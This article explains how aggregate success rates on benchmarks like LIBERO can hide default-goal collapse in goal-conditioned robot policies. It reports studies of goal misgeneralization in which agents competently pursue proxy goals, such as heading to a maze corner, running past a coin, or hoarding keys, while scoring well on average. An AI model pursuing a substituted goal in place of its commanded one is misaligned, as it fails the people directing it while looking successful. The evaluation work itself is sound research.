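# How aggregate success rates hide default-goal collapse in goal-conditioned agents

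## Goal-conditioned agents, default-goal collapse and the success rate

A goal-conditioned agent is an artificial agent that takes its goal as an input. A user supplies the goal at run time, and the agent should pursue only that goal. The goal may be a position on a map, an image of the desired outcome or a written instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate". Much of the recent research concerns vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are robot policies that map camera images and a written instruction to actions.

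Researchers mostly judge goal-conditioned agents by their success rate, the share of test episodes in which the agent reached the goal it was given. This average can hide default-goal collapse, in which an agent given an unfamiliar goal competently pursues a different one that was common in training. If the common goals also make up most of the test, the agent still scores well.

### Policies, goals and the success test

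A goal-conditioned policy π(a | s, g) is the probability that the agent chooses action a when it observes s and has received the goal g. For a VLA, s is the camera and joint-sensor readings, and g is the instruction.

To score an episode, an evaluator needs a test for whether the goal holds. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, use a goal predicate: a function that returns 1 for states of the world in which the goal holds and 0 for all others. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, spell out what this means for a whole episode. The agent succeeds if the predicate returns 1 at any step before time runs out. With G for the predicate, s_t for the state of the world at step t and H for the last step, the score Y of an episode is:

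Y = 1 if G(s_t, g) = 1 for some t ≤ H, and Y = 0 otherwise.

The pooled, or aggregate, success rate is the sum of Y over all test episodes divided by the number of episodes. It depends on both the agent and the goal mix, which is the share of test episodes that the evaluator gives to each goal.

Y records only whether the agent satisfied the commanded goal. If the agent was pursuing a different goal and satisfied the commanded one on the way, Y is still 1, and the episode is an accidental success. When Y is 0, the agent may have tried the task and failed, stood still, or done some other task perfectly.

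We also need to know which goals an agent practised. Let p(g) be the training distribution, the share of training that went to each goal. A frequent goal is one with a large share. The share within a particular scene often matters more than the overall share. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) distinguish the tasks a robot could feasibly carry out in a scene from the few that demonstrators usually record there. The rest stay under-observed in that scene, even if the robot met them elsewhere during large-scale pretraining. "Held-out goal" can therefore mean a goal the agent never trained on at all, or one it never trained on in the test scene. For example, a robot may have put bowls on plates in a hundred kitchens but never in its current one, where every demonstration had it open a drawer.

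### Default-goal collapse

Default-goal collapse occurs when an agent competently pursues a frequent training goal instead of the less familiar one the user commanded. For example, a kitchen robot told to put the bowl on the plate smoothly opens the drawer instead.

The extreme case of collapse is goal-blindness, where an agent behaves the same whatever the command, so that π(a | s, g) = π(a | s) for every g. But an agent can also obey every command it practised and fall back on a default only when the command is strange. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi et al., 2026) reports roughly this pattern in two versions of GR00T N1.7, a VLA from NVIDIA. Given the instruction for another trained task in the same scene, the two versions completed that task in 92% and 96% of episodes, so neither is goal-blind. Given an instruction that no robot could carry out, such as "paint the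 cabinet red", they completed some trained task anyway in 61% and 73% of episodes.

Training frequency does not always predict a single default. One of the two GR00T versions had learned from 20 demonstrations of each of ten tasks, but with an empty instruction it still favoured two of them, putting a wine bottle on a rack and turning on a stove. Other VLAs that Jang and colleagues tested in the same scenes favoured other tasks. Evaluators can use training frequency to guess the default, but they can identify it only by testing the model.

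Plain incompetence is a different matter again. A robot that reaches for the right bowl and drops it has the right goal and poor hands. The success test scores this the same as collapse, so an evaluator who wants to tell them apart must record more than Y. Jang and colleagues check the predicate of every task in the scene after every step, and then sort each episode into one of four categories:

- a completion, if the robot finished any task at all;
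- an attempt, if the gripper touched something but the robot finished nothing;
- non-contact motion, if the arm moved at least 5 cm and touched nothing;
- a non-start, if the arm stayed put.

Completing the wrong task is good evidence of collapse. A failed attempt is harder to interpret, because the robot may have been trying to do either the commanded task or the default. Checking which object the robot touched helps distinguish the two. Fang and colleagues record whether the gripper touched the object named in the instruction, and they separately count the episodes in which the robot attempts the scene's original training task.

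Some failures are hard to classify under these definitions. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) moved objects away from their training positions and recorded where the gripper first closed. Some VLAs went to the same spot whatever the instruction, which the paper calls a scene shortcut. Others went to where the requested object had been in training, which it calls an instruction shortcut. A policy with an instruction shortcut is not goal-blind, since a new request sends the arm to a new place. Whether it shows default-goal collapse depends on how the goal is described. If the goal is a position, the arm has gone to a familiar position instead of the right one, but if the goal is an object, the policy has picked the right object and the wrong location for it.

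All of these diagnoses need a distinguishing case, which is a test case where pursuing the default goal does not achieve the commanded one. If pursuing the default goal achieves both, an agent that follows commands and one that has collapsed to the default goal can get the same score.

### Goal misgeneralization

The idea is older than VLAs. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) studied what happens to agents that learn by trial and reward when the environment changes after training. An agent may lose its abilities, which they call a failure of capability generalization, or it may keep its abilities and use them to pursue the wrong goal, which they call goal misgeneralization.

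Their simplest example is a small grid maze. The start and goal squares stay fixed during training, and the policy learns to get from one to the other. If the goal then moves, a misgeneralizing policy walks efficiently to the old goal square. A policy that had only memorised a sequence of moves would get stuck if just the start square moved.

Langosco and colleagues formally tested this contrast. They computed how probable each path would be if it came from an agent seeking a square of the grid, averaged over all possible goal squares. They compared this with the path's probability under a "device", a mechanical policy with no goal. The calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that the path to the old goal square came from an agent, and about 0.07 for the stuck policy's path. By their definition, a policy misgeneralizes if its paths look like an agent's and its reward is low. They concede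 that the computation becomes intractable in large environments and that it is hard to choose a sensible prior over goals.

In larger games, Langosco and colleagues relied on observed behaviour. One agent was trained to find cheese that always lay in the upper right corner of a maze. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. In the video game CoinRun, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved it, the agent generally ran past it to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced this problem. They also estimated how often an agent that could not see the coin would hit it by accident, since even a fully misgeneralizing agent collects some coins.

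Identifying the substitute goal takes care. The CoinRun agent might have learned to move right or to go to the wall next to the coin's usual position, since both goals produce the same behaviour in training. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent went straight through it in all 114 episodes in which it got that far, so "move right" is the better description. A substitute goal need not be a place. Another agent was trained in mazes where keys were scarce and was rewarded only for opening chests. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to gather every key before opening the last chest.

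These agents never received a command. The cheese and the coin were part of what they saw, and the intended goal was the same in every episode. A goal-conditioned agent has an explicit input that names the goal, but if that input and the habitual destination agree throughout training, as in the maze, nothing in training forces the agent to use the input. A second difference affects measurement. The 2022 definition requires low reward on the test, but an agent with default-goal collapse may have low reward on unfamiliar goals and a high average over the whole test. An evaluator who applies the definition to the average will miss the collapse.

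### What recent papers call it

The term "default-goal collapse" describes a pattern of behaviour without implying a cause. Papers from 2025 and 2026 use other names for closely related failures, and most of those names do imply a cause.

Fang and colleagues call it a counterfactual failure when a VLA receives a feasible but under-observed instruction and carries out a well-learned task instead. They attribute these failures to vision shortcuts, in which the image alone suggests an action so strongly that the instruction cannot override it.

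Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, write of information collapse, and trace it to the training data. Let ℓ be the instruction, v the image and a the action. Their argument rests on an inequality from information theory:

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

The left-hand side is how much the instruction and the action reveal about each other, given the image. The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image. If ten instructions are equally common in one scene, the right-hand side is log₂ 10, about 3.3 bits. If every scene comes with only one instruction, the right-hand side is zero, so the left-hand side must be zero too. The demonstrations then contain no evidence that actions depend on instructions once the image is known.

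When each scene has only one instruction, a policy that ignores instructions fits the demonstrations perfectly, and so does a policy that would follow a different instruction if given one. Only experiments can show which of them training produces, and the result varies. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, swapped the instructions in scenes of this kind and found that one VLA ignored the swap almost entirely, while another sometimes followed the new instruction.

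### The LIBERO benchmark

Most of the evidence on VLAs comes from LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated tasks for a robot arm. Liu and colleagues built it to study lifelong learning, in which a robot learns one task after another, and VLA researchers later adopted it as a standard test. Each task has a written instruction, a distribution of starting positions and a goal predicate, which combines simple conditions such as "the drawer is open" or "one object is on another". Human operators steered the arm through 50 demonstrations of each task.

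*DIVA* (2026) describes the usual VLA evaluation, which covers 40 of these tasks in four suites of ten. In LIBERO-Spatial, the robot must always put one of two identical bowls on a plate, and the instruction specifies which bowl by its location. LIBERO-Object changes the object the robot must pick up. LIBERO-Goal keeps the same objects in the same arrangement and changes what the robot must do with them. LIBERO-Long consists of chores with several steps.

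The suites differ in how easily a robot can infer the task from the scene. Lian and colleagues point out that each scene in Spatial, Object and Long corresponds to a single task. Xie and Alanwar explain that each target in Object appears with its own set of surrounding objects, so the surroundings identify the target. In Goal, one kitchen scene serves all ten tasks, so a robot cannot tell from the image whether it should turn on the stove or push the plate.

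Fang and colleagues ran three prominent VLAs on the four suites with their normal instructions. The scores are success rates in per cent.

| Suite | What changes between tasks | Tasks per scene | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | which bowl to move | 1 | 97.6 | 96.8 | 98.8 |
| Object | which object to pick up | 1 | 98.4 | 98.8 | 98.2 |
| Goal | what to do in a fixed scene | 10 | 97.9 | 95.8 | 98.0 |
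| Long | a chore with several steps | 1 | 94.5 | 85.2 | 92.4 |
| Average | | | 97.1 | 94.2 | 96.9 |

Zhou and colleagues note that most VLAs now exceed 95% on LIBERO. Results vary slightly between laboratories. In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) measured 93.8% for π0.5 over 800 episodes.

These numbers are impressive for robot control, but the test tasks are the training tasks. Zhou and colleagues observe that a LIBERO test episode typically keeps the instruction, objects, visual surroundings and success predicate of a training task, and differs only by a slight shift in starting positions. The standard test therefore contains no held-out goals in either sense. In three of the four suites, the robot practises only one task in each scene, and the evaluator requests that same task there. If a developer reports a score of 95%, what can a reader conclude about whether the agent pursues the goal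 it is given?

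## What a pooled success rate adds up

A pooled success rate is a weighted average. Sort the test goals into groups, and let w_k be the share of test episodes that the evaluator gave to group k. Let s_k be the agent's success rate within that group. The pooled rate is then:

S = Σ w_k s_k,

where the weights w_k add up to 1. The weights come from whoever designed the test, and only the s_k depend on the agent.

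By this formula, a score of 95% gives only a lower bound on the success rate in any one group. The agent failed in 5% of episodes, and in the worst case all of those failures fell in one group, so the success rate in group k is at least 1 − (1 − S)/w_k. If the group made up half of the test, the agent reached at least 90% of that group's goals, and if it made up a tenth, at least 50%. If it made up a twentieth or less, the agent may have failed every time. The standard LIBERO test gives held-out goals no weight, so even a score of 100% puts no bound on the success rate for those goals.

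### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An evaluator gives 70% of the test episodes to frequent goals, 20% to held-out goals near frequent ones, and 10% to held-out goals far from any frequent goal. One agent has collapsed to the frequent goals. It is very good at reaching them, and it also passes 60% of the episodes with nearby held-out goals, because it often satisfies the commanded goal by accident on its way to a frequent one. A second agent always pursues the commanded goal but is less skilled, and fails 20% of the time whatever the goal.

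| Test goals | Share of episodes | Collapsed agent: success rate | Points added to S | Faithful agent: success rate | Points added to S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 70% | 95% | 66.5 | 80% | 56.0 |
| Held-out, near | 20% | 60% | 12.0 | 80% | 16.0 |
| Held-out, far | 10% | 2% | 0.2 | 80% | 8.0 |
| All | 100% | | 78.7 | | 80.0 |

The two agents differ by 78 points on the far goals but by only 1.3 points overall. Relative to the other agent, the collapsed agent's overall score loses 11.8 points from the held-out goals and gains 10.5 from the frequent ones. If the evaluator raised the share of frequent goals to 75% and kept the other two groups in proportion, the collapsed agent would score 81.4%, higher than the other agent.

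The weights also affect how much S rises when the agent improves. Raising the collapsed agent's success on frequent goals from 95% to 100% adds 3.5 points to S. Success on far goals would have to rise from 2% to 37% to add as much.

Two groups are enough for different behaviors to produce the same pooled success rate. In *SCAP* (2026), a robot is told to put a toy roof on either a red base or a wooden one, with the same number of trials for each instruction. A robot that always chose the red base and never dropped a roof would score 100% on one instruction and 0% on the other, for a pooled rate of 50%. A robot that always chose the correct base but dropped half its roofs would have the same pooled rate. *SCAP* therefore reports results for each instruction separately, to show whether a policy's successes are concentrated on one of them.

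Real results can be as uneven. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026), people watched the VLA π0.5 on 381 probes based on the LIBERO suites and labelled what it did. It followed the instruction correctly or nearly so in 26.5% of them. In 69.3% it fell back on the probe's source task, another task or a mixture. The probes belong to 14 groups, each defined by a rule, and the rate of correct behaviour ranges from 0% in six groups to 83% in one. One group of 60 probes, which reword a location, supplied 47 of the 101 correct outcomes. The pooled rate hides that π0.5 usually coped with two kinds of probe and rarely or never with most of the others.

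### Why averaging tolerates the wrong goal

Training usually maximises an average too, so a wrong goal can survive it for the same arithmetical reason. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem to this effect in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They compare a true goal, which the designer rewards, with a proxy goal, which calls for much the same behaviour in most training situations. A level is one complete situation, such as a maze with its walls, starting square and cheese. An agent's return in a level is its expected total reward, discounted so that later rewards count for less.

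Levels matter according to whether they separate the two goals:

- A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal.
- A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible return for the true goal.

The second definition requires only one such policy because there may be several ways to pursue a proxy. For example, a mouse heading for the corner of a maze might take a route that happens to cross the cheese, or an equally short one that misses it.

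Let α be the share of C-distinguishing levels in training and β their larger share in deployment, with all other levels non-distinguishing. The dangerous case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1. Real training is also imperfect, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume only that it finds some policy whose average return is within a tolerance ε of the best. Under Theorem 1, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, if α ≤ ε, then at least one policy meets this standard in training but pursues the proxy goal in deployment, where it falls more than βC short of the best return.

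The proof constructs the policy. Let π* be a policy that is optimal for the true goal in every level. Let π be a policy that pursues the proxy goal optimally in every level and, in each C-distinguishing level, does so in a way that falls more than C short. In the non-distinguishing levels π does exactly as well as π*. In the others it can lose at most 1, because no return is below 0 or above 1. Averaged over training, with V for the average return:

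V(π; training) ≥ V(π*; training) − α ≥ V(π*; training) − ε.

So π counts as near-optimal. In deployment it loses more than C on a share β of the levels:

V(π; deployment) < V(π*; deployment) − βC.

With the invented values α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 0.9 and C = 0.8, the policy falls at most 0.01 short in training, which is within the tolerance. In deployment, it falls more than 0.72 short.

The theorem proves only that such a policy can pass. Whether training finds it depends on which solutions the learning method tends to produce, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues do not model. An α above ε also does not guarantee safety. The policy in the proof loses more than αC in training, so a tolerance below αC excludes it, but a policy that fails in only some of the distinguishing levels may still pass.

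An evaluator can apply the first half of the proof directly to a test. If distinguishing cases make up 1% of the episodes, an agent that fails all of them loses one percentage point of its pooled success rate.

### Experiments in three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then trained agents to see whether this happens. They built three worlds modelled on the mazes of Langosco and colleagues, each a 13 × 13 grid with randomly placed walls. In each world, a simulated mouse learns by trial and reward.

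- In Cheese in the Corner, the mouse earns a reward for reaching the cheese. The cheese lies in the top left corner in non-distinguishing levels and can lie anywhere in distinguishing ones. The proxy goal is to reach the corner.
- In Cheese on a Dish, cheese and dish share a square in non-distinguishing levels and usually lie apart in distinguishing ones. Reaching either ends the episode, so a mouse that goes to a separate dish forfeits the cheese.
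- In Keys and Chests, the mouse earns rewards for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. With three keys and ten chests, a mouse that overvalues keys does little worse than one that wants only chests. With ten keys and three chests, it wastes time collecting keys it cannot use.

Domain randomization, the standard training method, draws fresh levels from a fixed mix throughout training and improves the agent's average return on them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share α of distinguishing levels from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 as baselines. They evaluated the agents on 256 levels drawn only from the distinguishing generator, so success on easy levels could not raise the score.

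In Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, standard training produced misgeneralizing agents until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the mix. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1% was enough. Langosco and colleagues had greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun with 2%, so no single share seems safe for all environments.

The threshold also depends on how the agent receives its observations. In Cheese on a Dish, Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately favoured the proxy by including the dish's position six times in the input and the cheese's position once. When they gave each position once, standard training was fairly robust even at small α. Longer training also helped a little. At α = 0.001 in the same world, agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. At smaller α, further training brought diminishing returns, even up to 1.5 billion steps. The improvement fits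 the theorem, since longer training should shrink the tolerance ε.

The failing agents still earned high returns on non-distinguishing levels in both cheese worlds, at every value of α. The same was true in Keys and Chests, except for agents that had trained only on distinguishing levels and had never seen a level with few keys. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also scored the agents on the proxy goal in distinguishing levels, and found that proxy returns were high where true returns were low; the mice were walking to the corner or the dish. If anyone had tested the agents on a sample from their own training mix, with 99% or more non-distinguishing levels, nearly all of the score would have come from levels where the wrong goal works perfectly.

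An average over distinguishing levels is also a pooled figure, and one experiment breaks it down by cheese position. In Cheese in the Corner, Abdel Sadek and colleagues fixed the walls and the starting square, moved the cheese through 122 positions, and mapped the agent's average return for each one. Agents trained with a higher α reached the cheese in more of the maze, but some maps still had blind spots, positions where the agent failed although it did well elsewhere. The maps come from one training run per setting, so the exact location of a blind spot may be an accident of that run.

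Like the agents of Langosco and colleagues, these mice saw their goal in the scene and received no command. The theorem could cover a commanded agent if the command were part of the state, so that "go to the cheese" and "go to the dish" became different levels, but the experiments do not test this. They show that a wrong goal can survive training on an average when the cases that distinguish it from the right goal are rare. They do not establish how large a share of those cases a robot that follows instructions would need to learn the right goal.

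### The case for the average

A pooled success rate can tell users how often the agent will do what it is told. S is an unbiased estimate of this if commands arrive in deployment in the same proportions as in the test and the agent does as well within each group as it did there. In the invented example, the collapsed agent would carry out about 787 of every 1,000 commands and the faithful agent 800. If a developer raised the collapsed agent's success on frequent goals to 97%, it would carry out 801, and a user who only counts successes would be right to prefer it.

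This defence holds only if the mix of commands stays the same, however. Suppose the same two agents move to a home where 20% of commands name frequent goals, 30% near ones and 50% far ones. The faithful agent still succeeds 80% of the time, but the collapsed agent drops to 38%, although neither agent has changed. The condition is especially hard to meet for goal-conditioned agents, because people give an agent a goal input so that they can ask for things its designers did not prepare it for. Because pooled scores depend on the mix, scores from tests with different mixes are also not directly comparable.

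S is weak evidence about which goal an agent pursues, even when the mix is right. Here the collapsed agent should score 78.7% and the faithful one 80%, so a measured score of 79% hardly favours either. On 100 episodes with far goals, the collapsed agent should succeed about twice and the faithful one about 80 times. The evaluator may already have those episodes, but averaging them with 900 others hides most of the difference.

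The average also counts all failures alike, though a user may mind a wrong task much more than a dropped bowl.

### Choosing the weights

To average over goals, an evaluator has to choose how to weight them. The simplest option is to count every episode equally. This weights each goal by its number of trials, which may reflect only convenience. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, one of the 14 groups has 60 probes and another has three. Weighting the groups equally would lower the rate of correct behaviour from 26.5% to 19.6%.

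The evaluator can remove this accident by computing a success rate for each goal and averaging the rates, which counts every goal equally. If every goal has the same number of trials, this average equals the pooled rate.

In *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Florensa, Held and colleagues (2018) trained simulated agents to reach any position in a space. Their objective was coverage, the average probability of success over goals drawn uniformly from the space. They chose the uniform distribution for simplicity and noted that any other would do. During training, they favoured goals that the agent currently reached between 10% and 90% of the time, but coverage still weighted all feasible goals equally. An agent that could reach only the practised part of a maze would therefore have low coverage, however reliably it got there.

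Uniform weights are less natural for goals that are instructions than for positions in a maze, where they give equal areas equal weight. With a list of tasks, the weights depend on how the designer divided the list, because two wordings of the same request may count as one goal or two. A uniform average over familiar tasks also gives unfamiliar ones no weight.

*RoboFollow* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the mix of tasks can affect a pooled success rate. It tests robots in four kinds of scene and at four levels of novelty, and averages completion rates with equal weight on each task. Averaged over the scenes, π0.5 completed about 90% of tasks under training conditions, 50% when objects had swapped places, 27% when the instruction recombined familiar terms in a new way, and 23% when both changed. Weighting the four levels equally gives a score of 47.3%. Giving training conditions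 70% of the weight and each of the other levels 10% would raise the score to 73%.

A third option is to weight each goal by its share of the training data. This makes sense if people collected demonstrations of the tasks users most often want. But it gives the most weight to the goals a collapsed agent still reaches.

In *Beyond the Majority*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small VLA, MiniVLA, on ten LIBERO tasks with between five and 46 demonstrations each. Its average success rate was 26.6% with every task weighted equally. Weighting the same results by number of demonstrations gives 41.8%. The four tasks with the fewest demonstrations, whose success rates ranged from 0% to 4.4%, carry 40% of the weight in the first average and 17% in the second. In *Evidence-Guided Counterfactual Learning for Long-Tailed Robotic Policies*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained the same model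 on the same data and got higher success rates but a similar gap, 40.8% with equal weights and 52.1% with tasks weighted by demonstrations.

A gap like this shows that the robot does worse on rare tasks, but not necessarily because it pursues frequent ones instead. Zhu and colleagues attribute the failures to poor spatial reasoning. Their robot was about four times as likely to fail while approaching the object as one trained on the full data. An arm that headed for the wrong object would also fail at this stage, so the figure is also consistent with default-goal collapse.

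In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues tested which of two objects, one on each side of a container, the arm first moved towards. One object had up to 20 times as many demonstrations as the other. When the instruction named the object with fewer demonstrations, the arm started towards the other one more often as the imbalance grew. Swapping which object had more demonstrations reversed the preference. This is closer to default-goal collapse, though starting towards the wrong object is not the same as completing the wrong task.

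Weights can also reflect how much a failure matters. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) proposes judging a system by several partial criteria, each with its own acceptable threshold, and notes that a criterion about hazards can carry substantial weight even if hazards are rare in ordinary driving. Under such a rule, an agent that reaches only 2% of far goals could fail the evaluation no matter how few of the test goals are far.

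In the extreme case, an adversary chooses the weights. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied this as a training method. The adversary looks for levels with high regret, the gap between the best achievable return and the agent's own. If the agent heads for the corner regardless of where the cheese is, the adversary gives it levels with the cheese elsewhere. The researchers prove that a policy within ε of the best worst-case regret is also within ε of the best average return under every possible mix of levels. In their experiments, agents trained against the most capable adversary, which could compute the best achievable return exactly, generalized well in all three worlds at every positive α tested. When the adversary had to estimate that return from experience, agents did worse in Keys and Chests than they did with standard training.

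They also tried an adversary that only looked for levels with low returns. In Cheese in the Corner, for most training mixes, about 80% of the levels it stored were mazes where walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, and the agents learned little. An evaluator who reports only the worst group's success rate runs a similar risk, because that group may contain goals that no agent could reach. The evaluator can avoid this by comparing each group's success rate with what a capable agent could achieve on the same goals.

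Different weights can also change which agent ranks first. On *ManipScope* (2026), a benchmark of robot manipulation, the model G0.5 has the highest overall success rate at 40.40% but does not lead in every family of tasks, so an evaluator who cared mostly about a family in which another model leads would pick that model instead. If the developers publish the success rate of each group, readers can compute an average weighted for their own use, but they cannot include groups that the benchmark did not test.

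## What an agent that ignores its goal would score

An agent can reach a goal without using its goal input. It may pass through the goal on its way to somewhere else, or the goal may be the only one it practised in that scene. A success rate therefore means little unless the evaluator knows what an agent that ignored its goal would score on the same test.

Evaluators can choose from five baselines. All of them keep the starting states, time limit and success test of the real evaluation.

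| Baseline | How to run it | What it rules out if the real agent scores far higher |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | Draw every action at random | Goals that almost any movement reaches |
| No action | Hold the agent still | Goals that hold at the start or come about by themselves |
| Training without the goal | Train a second policy in the same way with the goal input masked | Scenes that give the goal away |
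| Goal removed at test | Give the trained policy an empty goal | A policy that behaves the same without a goal |
| Goals shuffled at test | Give the trained policy another episode's goal, but score it on the original | A policy that needs some goal as input but ignores its content |

### Random actions and no action

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) compares its trained agents with one that acts at random. In its Monster Gridworld, an agent on a 14 × 14 grid gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it without a shield. Each shield destroys one monster, so shields are useful only while monsters remain.

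Some agents were trained on 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always present. In 200-step test episodes, they often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields and collected fewer apples as a result. Agents trained on 100-step or 200-step episodes also picked up shields after the monsters were gone, but at roughly the rate of a random agent. Any agent that crosses the grid to fetch apples will walk over some shields. Comparing its rate with the random agent's helps the evaluator avoid mistaking these accidental pickups for a goal.

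An agent can also score worse than a random policy. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and had learned to do this by following a partner that knew the order. When they replaced the partner with one that chose the wrong spheres, the agent kept following and scored far below a random policy. An agent that scores below random is probably pursuing a different goal competently.

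Random actions and no action are weak baselines for VLAs. A robot arm that moves at random will hardly ever put a bowl on a plate. A robot that skilfully performs the same task in every episode can easily beat both baselines without using its instruction.

### Training without the goal

A stronger test is to train a second policy on the same demonstrations without showing it the goal. Its score measures how much the scene alone determines what to do.

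Lian and colleagues did this with a VLA built on the vision-language model Qwen3-VL. They first tested it on 24 tabletop tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated benchmark. The version that learned from images alone succeeded in 44.6% of episodes, and the version with instructions in 47.8%. They then trained on all four LIBERO suites together, with these success rates in per cent:

| Suite | Tasks per scene | Trained with instructions | Trained without |
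|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 1 | 97.8 | 90.2 |
| Object | 1 | 98.8 | 99.6 |
| Long | 1 | 92.0 | 86.0 |
| Goal | 10 | 97.4 | 9.8 |
| Mean | | 96.5 | 71.4 |

A robot that has never received an instruction can therefore average more than 70% on the standard VLA benchmark. Lian and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. With v for the image, ℓ for the instruction and a for the action, the policy that best fits the demonstrations is:

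π(a | v, ℓ) = p(ℓ | a, v) p(a | v) / p(ℓ | v).

If every scene has only one instruction, the image determines ℓ, so p(ℓ | v) and p(ℓ | a, v) both equal 1. The right-hand side reduces to p(a | v), which does not depend on the instruction. Their bound I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v) also falls to zero in this case.

The baseline, a version of the VLA trained without instructions, scores 99.6% on Object, so a high score on Object is no evidence that a robot follows instructions. This does not prove that the version trained with instructions ignores them, because the two are separate networks.

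The result can be very different when the test scenes are unfamiliar. Lian and colleagues also trained on BridgeData V2 and Fractal, two collections of robot demonstrations in varied scenes. The final training error was 0.13 for the image-only version and 0.08 for the version with instructions. They call these comparable, although the first is about 60% higher. On SimplerEnv, a simulated benchmark that looks different from the training scenes, the image-only version almost never succeeded, while a VLA of the same design with instructions scored 55.2%. They conclude that visual shortcuts fail outside the training conditions. The unfamiliar images may have failed to suggest the right task, or they may have disrupted the robot's control of its arm, and we can't tell which from the success rate. Either way, the shortcuts this image-only policy learned could not have produced a score of 55% on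 SimplerEnv.

### The 1/k ceiling

The image-only policy scored about one in ten on the Goal suite because ten tasks share one scene. Suppose that k goals share a scene and that the evaluator commands each of them in 1/k of the episodes. Let q_j be the probability that an episode satisfies goal j. For a goal-blind agent, q_j is the same whatever the command. The agent therefore succeeds with probability q_1 when the command is goal 1, with probability q_2 when it is goal 2, and so on. Its overall success rate is:

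S = (q_1 + q_2 + … + q_k) / k.

If no episode can satisfy two goals, the q_j add up to at most 1, and so:

S ≤ 1/k.

Hou and Zhao state this ceiling as a design principle of their benchmark, LangGap. A goal-blind agent reaches it by completing one of the k tasks in every episode, and its expected score is the same whether it turns on the stove every time or picks a task at random. The image-only policy's 9.8% on Goal is therefore close to the best any robot could do there without an instruction.

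The derivation assumes that each goal makes up an equal share of the episodes. If goal j instead makes up a share w_j, then S = Σ w_j q_j, and the ceiling is the largest w_j. If one goal makes up 70% of the episodes, an agent that always pursues it can score up to 70% while ignoring every command.

The 1/k ceiling also holds only if goals exclude each other. If one episode can satisfy up to m goals, the ceiling rises to m/k. When success at any step counts, m can depend on the time limit, because an agent with more time may complete more tasks in a row. For example, a robot with time for three of ten kitchen tasks could score 30% without being given any instruction.

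Finally, the rest of the input must not reveal the command. If the arm started in a slightly different position for each task, a policy could learn to infer the task from that position.

The ceiling for a test with several scenes is the average of the scenes' ceilings, weighted by each scene's share of the episodes. If every task has the same weight and the goals within each scene are mutually exclusive, this average is the number of scenes divided by the number of tasks. The four LIBERO suites have 31 scenes for 40 tasks, which gives a ceiling of 77.5%. LangGap adds 59 tasks in the same scenes, which lowers the ceiling to 31/99, or 31.3%.

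The ceiling is also related to the information bound. Let H be the uncertainty, in bits, about the test command once the agent has seen the scene. H is an average of −log₂ w_j over the commands, so the largest w_j, which is the ceiling, is at least 2^(−H). With one command per scene, H is 0 and the ceiling is 100%. With ten equally common commands, H is about 3.3 bits and the ceiling is 10%. To keep the ceiling low, a designer must therefore make the command hard to predict from the scene.

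### Removing the goal at test

Training a second policy is expensive, and many evaluators cannot do it because they have only the finished model. They can instead run that model with an empty instruction. Fang and colleagues did this with three VLAs on LIBERO, with these success rates in per cent:

| Model | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average | Average with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
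| OpenVLA-OFT | 83.2 | 98.2 | 10.0 | 85.0 | 69.1 | 97.1 |
| π0 | 28.0 | 26.8 | 3.4 | 15.6 | 18.5 | 94.2 |
| π0.5 | 68.2 | 56.6 | 10.2 | 71.6 | 51.7 | 96.9 |

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports a similar test. With an empty instruction on Goal, π0.5 scored 6%, OpenVLA-OFT 12% and X-VLA, a smaller model, 10%. The 12% is six successes in 50 episodes. A goal-blind agent could average up to five, so the difference is well within chance.

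On other suites, the two laboratories got different results. For π0.5 on Object, Fang and colleagues measured 56.6% and Grant and colleagues measured 22%. For OpenVLA-OFT on Spatial, Fang's group measured 83.2% and Grant's group measured 58%. Random variation over 50 episodes is typically six or seven points, so it is very unlikely to explain these gaps. The laboratories may have used different model versions or emptied the input in different ways. Evaluators should not treat a single removal score as a fixed property of a model.

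In a third test, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, rewrote LIBERO's instructions in richer and more complicated language. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell only from 97.1% to 81.5%, which could mean that the model could interpret the new wording or that instructions had little effect on its actions. To find out which, they left the instruction blank. Success on Object hardly changed, which agrees with the other two laboratories' results.

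However, Fei and colleagues also write that OpenVLA-OFT got significantly worse only on Long, and they suggest that long chores depend more on instructions. This seems inconsistent with the 10% and 12% that the others measured on Goal, and with the 85% that Fang and colleagues measured on Long. The low Goal scores are more credible, since the 1/k ceiling implies that a robot with no instruction should not exceed 10% on Goal unless something else reveals the task.

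#### Reliance or disruption

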